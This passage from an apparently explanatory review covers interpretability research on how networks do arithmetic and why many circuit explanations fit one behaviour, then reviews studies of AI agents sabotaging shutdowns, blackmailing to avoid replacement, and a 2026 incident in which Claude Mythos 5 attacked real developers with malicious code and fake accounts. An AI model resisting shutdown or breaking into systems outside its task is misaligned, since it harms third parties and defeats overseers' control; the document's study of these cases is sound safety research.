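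Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. In a common case, the set has five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so this case needs at least 25. The same mathematical group has another four-dimensional representation whose smallest set has ten vectors, which requires at least 100 neurons. This difference explains why networks learn the first representation much more often, which was a puzzle in the earlier work because both representations have four dimensions.

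### Proofs as a test of explanations

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew could not work that way, and the results again favored the coset account. The original results are consistent with the coset account, but the interventions would have given similar support to a wrong explanation.

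Wu and colleagues therefore tested explanations by asking how much accuracy each one could guarantee. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the idealized network's margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could reduce this margin.
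4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

If the idealized margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the right answer still wins by at least 2. If the reduction could be 6, the right answer might lose. The calculation must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. It should also be faster than testing every input, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation.

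Researchers trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were always right. A check based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4 percent on average. A check based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0 percent for every network.

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failed proofs, they found that many of the networks did not fit their explanation, even though all the networks had the neuron properties that the earlier teams described. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without the departures they identified, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

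A guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation. To turn the coset account into a proof, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it left unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They see proofs as complementing interventions, which can provide strong evidence against an explanation when they fail. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, though another explanation may have an equally tight one.

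Chun Hei Yip and colleagues used a related approach on modular addition. They found that the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. The Pizza account had described this step only roughly.

### Trigonometry or rules of thumb?

Language models are too large to test on every input, so the evidence about how they add comes mainly from interventions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number on a line that tracks its size and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 numbers distinguishes odd from even, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark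 call this combined representation a helix.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in an approximation of the right number's activation. Patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by as much as 8.34. An approximation from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the match.

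Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the answer at the last token of the prompt. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to that token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This is good evidence that the model represents the sum on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also consider it compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the trigonometric multiplication that defines the Clock, and a Pizza-like method would also end with a position on a circle for the sum. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

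Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already given a different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which covers two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two Llama models. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules held in separate neurons. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's logit, and enough rules together make that logit the highest.

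An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues then set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems where the rule applied, and usually fell less on other problems. This difference supports the claim that the neurons have specific functions. Zeroing can mislead when neurons supply a constant signal, as the capital-city neurons did, but removing a constant signal would probably have lowered accuracy about equally on both sets of problems.

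More of these rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had thought the model might fail where too few applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that activates whenever the first number is even fits both a simple rule and a wave that repeats every two numbers. Removing the neuron can't show which description is right, because both predict the same errors. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves of this kind but call them only part of the mechanism. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 is harder to describe as a repeating wave.

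A better question is whether the neurons work independently or together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform much of the computation for addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron adds its own vector, and together the vectors point to the answer's position on that group's circle. For a sum of 22, the period-5 and period-20 groups both point to 2. An unordered collection of rules would not need this arrangement. But two of the neurons also look much like heuristics. One responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other responds to two even numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed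 only these two, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers, which are odd when the right answer is even and vice versa.

In this model, at least, the heuristics can be parts of a trigonometric method. Many of the 28 neurons multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other when the model answers questions about months, days or hours. The Clock method uses this kind of operation, though Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons compute its trigonometric identities. On ordinary addition, each of the two signals depends on both numbers.

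Feucht and colleagues also distinguished between two explanations of how the model answers "What is six months after August?" It might add directly on a circle of 12 months, or it might calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give February, so the researchers patched part of the layer's activation into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had calculated 14, it should now answer 14.

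The model gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never named a month. Questions with the same final month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. In the other direction, patching the activation from "6+8=" into other questions about months made the model answer February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers these questions correctly. Even when the model had named the wrong month, patching revealed the right sum in 63 percent of cases, so many of its mistakes came from converting the sum to a month.

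The researchers also changed the model's answers by adjusting the circles directly, but they had to multiply the normal signal by 10. A change that large may push activations outside their natural range, so the patching results are better evidence.

These findings do not rule out other methods. Feucht and colleagues explain one layer of one model, on addition. Nikankin and colleagues studied 16 layers and four operations, and about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The helix also describes numbers less well in division and in multiplication by 1.5, where the general-purpose summary did better in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that speaking of "the" addition circuit hides something important.

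The method may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined models trained from scratch on addition. When an answer took several tokens, predicting each token required computing a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circular representations. When the answer fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

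## When several explanations pass the same tests

Zhong's team could tell the Clock from the Pizza because the two algorithms predicted different logits. In other cases, every proposed explanation does equally well on the available tests. Identifiability, a term from statistics, is the question of whether those tests can single out one explanation. For example, if y = (a + b) × x, then a = 1 and b = 4 predict the same values of y as a = 2 and b = 3. Data on x and y can identify the sum of a and b, but no amount of data will reveal a and b separately.

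*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that identifiability, or whether only one explanation fits, depends on both the network and the task the researcher sets. The task includes the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. Asking fewer questions never makes it easier to single out one explanation, because any explanation that answered all the questions still answers those that remain, and others may now do so equally well.

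Explanations can tie for two reasons. One is underspecification, where many different explanations fit the data. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behavior. For example, either of two parts, A and B, may be enough to switch on an output. If A and B are always on together, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are equally accurate and equally simple. The usual remedy for overdetermination is more targeted interventions.

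### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Each explanation consists of an algorithm, built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if their algorithms or locations differ.

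Interpretability researchers search for explanations in two main ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested both:

- In a circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that always computed XOR correctly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons.
- In an algorithm-first search, they began with a logical formula for XOR, looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and checked each match with interchange interventions.

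The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 places in the network where one or the other had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas had perfect matches. In a second XOR network, a search over all 56 formulas up to a certain depth found perfect matches for four of them.

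Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

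These totals overstate the disagreement, because some interpretations differ only in how they label the neurons. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Each assigns every neuron a logic gate and a cutoff that separates activations meaning 0 from those meaning 1. The 24 interpretations use only six different sets of cutoffs, so several divide the activations in the same way and differ only in the gates they assign.

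In half of the interpretations, for example, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is also 1, so the next layer never receives a 0 from the NAND neuron and a 1 from the NOR neuron at the same time. A later neuron that copies NAND and one that computes "NAND or NOR" would differ only on that combination. An experimenter could create it by combining the NAND neuron's normal activation on the input 1, 1 with the NOR neuron's normal activation on the input 0, 0.

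The six sets of cutoffs would remain, but some of this disagreement comes from allowing only gates with two values. The same first-layer neuron computes NAND with one cutoff and NOR with another, so its activations must fall into three groups, according to whether zero, one or two of the inputs are 1. The explanation "this neuron counts the ones" would cover both readings, but Méloux and colleagues' search could not produce it.

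### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a simple copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band of frequency in Pythia's training data. The bands had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often.

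The team found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections (edges) between attention heads and MLP layers. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. The team ran ACDC three times for each combination of five models and five conditions, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits were good by the usual standards. Each did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and deleting any one of them left the model with at most one right answer in 225.

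The circuits also appeared specialized. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
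|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Word frequency did not explain most of the variation, since even circuits from the same frequency band shared only 39 percent of their edges in the largest model. ACDC's procedure helps explain the low overlap. If either of two edges is enough, deleting one makes the other essential, so the order of testing decides which one survives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed this on the name task in GPT-2 by changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, 174 appeared in all of them.

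### Testing a circuit on the other circuits' inputs

Differences in structure do not show that the model handles rare and common words differently. A cross-condition transfer test checks this by running a circuit found with one kind of input on another kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues concentrated on the edges that appeared in only one condition. They added these to the edges found in all five, and compared the gains in accuracy:

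transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the condition where the edges came from

If the extra edges did something special for rare words, they should help much less with common words. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97 percent as much. The same number of random edges added about 1 point.

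The circuits also had a shared core. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five did much worse, as the table shows, but this stricter core still contained most of the components known to be involved in copying. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

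Researchers could easily miss how incomplete the strict core is, because most evaluate circuits less strictly. Suppose a head sends signals to 100 later parts, and the circuit includes one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and corrupts the other 99, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the head is the source of an edge in the circuit. Switching to the source-level test raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Full circuits gained much less, since most already score well at the edge level.

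Bayat Makou and colleagues call the circuits functionally interchangeable, but other results support this less strongly than they suggest. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1 percent on higher-frequency words, while circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7 percent on lower-frequency words. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Their explanation is plausible because the gap reversed in four of the five models on a grammar task where those circuits were not consistently larger.

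The paper also reports that in models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits were right or wrong together on 78 to 93 percent of examples. The circuits in these models had average accuracies of 88 to 96 percent, so they would agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The circuits therefore succeed about equally often, but there is little sign that they fail on the same examples.

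In another test, the team swapped the internal state at the last token between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 percent of the time. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they encoded their answers in the same format.

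### Would the test have found a real difference?

A null result means little if the method could not have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, while removing MLP layers did the reverse.

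Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6 percent, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. The method detected the difference in all six models, which shows that the transfer test does not always indicate a shared mechanism. But this was an easy case because the two rules relied on different types of component, whereas two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their heads.

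The main experiment could also have missed a weak specialization. Edges helped their own condition 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that their ablation method produced this advantage, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zero ablation left the larger models near chance, so there was little accuracy left to compare. When the researchers used averages instead, the advantage grew to about 7 points in two of the models but was no longer statistically significant.

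ACDC also keeps or deletes each edge for all token positions at once, so the transfer test would not show whether rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. The team did not examine features inside the components either. The evidence covers one family of models and two tasks. The grammar task gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94 to 99 percent. The null result is good evidence against large edge-level differences between the frequency bands.

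### Does a separate circuit mean a separate mechanism?

Chen and colleagues argue for a more radical conclusion, that many distinct mechanisms for the name task are active in GPT-2 at the same time. They searched for circuits with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier ones, and found two that did the task perfectly. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. After 20 searches, just 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

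Their own removal test is evidence against the two circuits being independent mechanisms. When they deleted everything in the first circuit, the remaining network still contained 93 percent of the second circuit's edges, but its accuracy was 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names. An independent second circuit should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. In the second case, the search may have assembled a subnetwork that can do the task but does not show how the full model does it.

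Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of only three edges that was right 86.7 percent of the time. Without these edges, they could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task, but they could after splitting the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. They conclude that the three edges are not essential, but splitting the prompts changes the task. In one group the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit that copies the first name would succeed. Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model had almost no effect, while deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent.

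In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that such circuits are equivalent. He varied seven analysis choices for the name task in GPT-2 Small, including the ablation method and the measure of success, using only options from published implementations. The 7,561 resulting circuits had a median overlap of 4 percent. The most common summary placed the behavior mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The circuits' errors were also almost unrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

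A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Circuits that can't do the task are not evidence about whether working circuits are equivalent. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including in the larger circuits, where accuracy reached 95 percent. This fits the agreement figures for the copying task and suggests that circuits with the same accuracy can have quite different flaws.

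### What should count as the explanation?

One response is to report all the circuits that pass as an equivalence class instead of choosing one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this when the evidence does not support a unique explanation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues describe ACDC as sampling from such a class. This works well for the copying task, where a researcher can report the edges that most runs share and how much the rest vary. For the XOR networks, a list of every formula and location would accurately show the uncertainty, but it would not explain how the network computes XOR. The circuits in a class are also equivalent only on the tests that defined it, and Mahale's results show that equal accuracy is a weak test.

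*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition into parts, arguing that mechanisms exist at several levels and that no level is uniquely correct. On this view, explanations can conflict at one level and agree at another. The copying circuits, for example, differ in their edges but share the heads that do the copying. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility by comparing only explanations at the same level, and still found conflicts. The neuron that counts ones suggests that a poorly chosen level can create some of those conflicts, but that doesn't explain why the same formula fits in many different places.

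Other researchers hope that stricter criteria will leave only one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers mostly judge each circuit by itself, with little attention to how circuits relate. Stricter tests do reduce the variation among circuits that pass. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reported 12 similarly faithful circuits per task, with typical overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7. Its method requires a circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. When Chen and colleagues used this method on the name task, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34, compared with 0.06 when they required only the right answer.

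Narrowing the candidates to a single explanation is harder. Preferring the simplest one does not help when two are equally simple, as with A and B above. Interchange interventions are among the strictest tests available, but several XOR formulas passed them perfectly, and flexible alignment maps make them even easier to pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, including the parts the explanation leaves out. Nobody has shown that this requirement would leave only one explanation in a realistic model.

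The last position is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results. For some purposes any of the 75 copying circuits would be enough, since deleting any of them stops the model from copying. But a circuit that predicts how often the model succeeds may not predict which examples the model gets wrong. Explanations that work equally well on familiar inputs can also make different predictions on new ones, and then a user has to know which one to trust.

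### Rivals or two drawings of one mechanism

Two explanations are rivals if, at the level of detail both claim to describe, they predict different results for some input or intervention that researchers could try. Otherwise, they are two descriptions of the same mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza are rivals because they predict different mistakes when only one circle remains. The two readings of the later XOR neuron are also rivals, although only an intervention can produce the combination of signals for which their predictions differ.

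Whether two circuits are rival explanations depends on what researchers claim about them. If one team says that the model can copy rare words only with a certain set of edges, and another team names a different set, their claims conflict. Both claims are wrong if each set is enough on its own. If both teams say only that the model copies using induction heads, their circuits are two descriptions of the same mechanism. It is unclear whether the separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found are rival explanations, because each group could change the model's answer but nobody has shown that they do so in the same way.

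Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize this distinction in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for this, they create variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, then check whether one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. The score is near 1 if the networks are indistinguishable by this test and near 0 if they are clearly different.

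The score was tested on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers revealed little about which method they used. Sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. The score therefore separated broad differences in method from smaller differences within a method.

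On the name task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva created variants of these trained models by changing parts outside the circuits from those same studies. If a published circuit is only one of many, some of the changes may have altered the mechanism they were meant to preserve.

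## Testing why AI agents misbehave by changing the situation

The rival explanations so far have involved heads, neurons and features. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, and when one does something harmful, people usually explain it by goals and beliefs instead, such as that it was trying to survive or that it mistook a real target for part of an exercise. Researchers mostly test these explanations by changing what the model reads. This requires no access to its activations, but adding a single sentence can change several things at once.

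### Why do models interfere with a shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of easy math problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

The models might have been preserving themselves, but they had also been told to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) compared these explanations in a similar setup with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times.

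| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The last two rows are the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that valued its survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist after finishing the problems, and a stronger reason if it was about to be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in these versions, over 500 runs each.

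The 7 percent in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted all other runs as failures, including those where it tried to save work or submit answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 percent. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested a third explanation, that the model treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This possibility came up in its reasoning in 33 percent of the failures without an advance instruction and 89 percent of those with one. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

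The improvement from 84 to 100 percent may come partly from clearer directions. The new instructions ranked shutdown above the math problems, but they also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because in some runs it had stopped, apparently thinking that this was how to comply.

Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, made the instruction stronger in steps, ending with a version that gave allowing a shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported sabotage in up to 97 percent of runs. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own setup, it worked less well than the wording they had written. Palisade could not eliminate resistance with Rajamanoharan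 and Nanda's wording either, although it had worked for them.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extended Palisade's tests to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Because the system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, this result fits a model that gives more weight to the user's task than to those instructions. A survival drive does not predict the difference, since the threat to the model is the same in both cases.

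Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to finish their task. The remaining disagreement is whether confusion over conflicting instructions is enough to explain the resistance. Confusion explains Gemini's results well. But OpenAI's models still showed some resistance when given an instruction that outranked "literally any other instruction." Such an instruction leaves little room for confusion, so their resistance points to a strong tendency to complete tasks.

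A critic commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post thought this tendency was the problem, because almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, and so a capable agent will have a reason to resist whatever its task is. One of the researchers replied that a goal from a prompt can be overridden by another line in the prompt, which makes it much less dangerous than a goal the model carries between contexts. The shutdown tests don't show which view is right, because every goal in them came from a prompt. Another commenter suggested giving a model the conflicting goal through training instead.

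Other scenarios fit the confusion account less easily. A third commenter quoted an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail when they were about to be replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including the models' distrust of the setup. Fortune (2026) described University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, which self-preservation alone would not explain.

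### Did the model attack because it took the target for a simulation?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated networks, with internet access left on and some safety filters turned off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had affected real people and organizations outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an unconnected software developer's project and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

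The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested an innocent explanation, that it attacked them because it thought they weren't real. Alternatively, it might have attacked because that seemed the best way to complete its task, whether or not they were real. AISI said in August that it did not yet know how far the model believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

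AISI announced the results of its replays in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulator with no internet access or asked it about the developer.

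If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the true rate could be as low as about 89 percent with that many runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25. As in the shutdown tests, an explicit order changed the model's behavior much more than facts that should have led to the same decision.

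This is good evidence that the stated belief did not drive the attack. It is weaker evidence that the model recognized the harm while attacking, because its answers and actions came from separate runs, and asking about harm draws the model's attention to it in a way the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also varied with the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions.

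The replays also started when the model was about to attack, which may have made it hard to stop. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognizing harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Adding the same 16 facts at the start of the task would test whether the timing mattered.

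Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which its conclusion depended on what would let it continue the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, all of which favored the conclusion that the situation was a simulation. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged project, although many ordinary developers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it treated the date 2026 as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded such reasoning when it helped complete tasks, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

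### Similar attacks, different explanations

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, all in tests run for Anthropic. Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic had said the models appeared to attack because they thought their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs.

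Anthropic's researchers reran three of the models from chosen points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence, and the models responded differently.

| Model | What it said about the target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, but unambiguous evidence stopped the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | It was a real company and part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely |
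| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet, until the model realized its mistake and stopped | The model usually continued the attack |

Opus 4.7's mistake about its authorization explains much of what it did, but Mythos 5 would have done much the same without its mistake about whether its situation was real. The reruns suggest that the research model's decision to stop in the original run, which looked like good judgment, was partly luck. The Mythos 5 result also qualifies AISI's, because strong enough evidence that the situation was real did stop the model in Anthropic's incident, though the targets and the edits were different.

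In another test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely than the original to read these results as signs of a real system. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning. But the copies also didn't see the statement that the model had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. A better comparison would keep that statement and remove only the model's own plans and reasoning.

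### Good values or suspicion of a test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an outside party was a tempting target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
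|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier.

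The newer Claude models might have scored well because training gave them better values, or because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified the purpose of the test 45 percent of the time when asked. The newer Claude models voiced it far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic was more inclined to credit its training.

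Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not used. This intervention shows that training can change the score. It would be more convincing evidence that the model's reasoning became less biased if Anthropic had also shown that the extra training did not make models better at recognizing tests.

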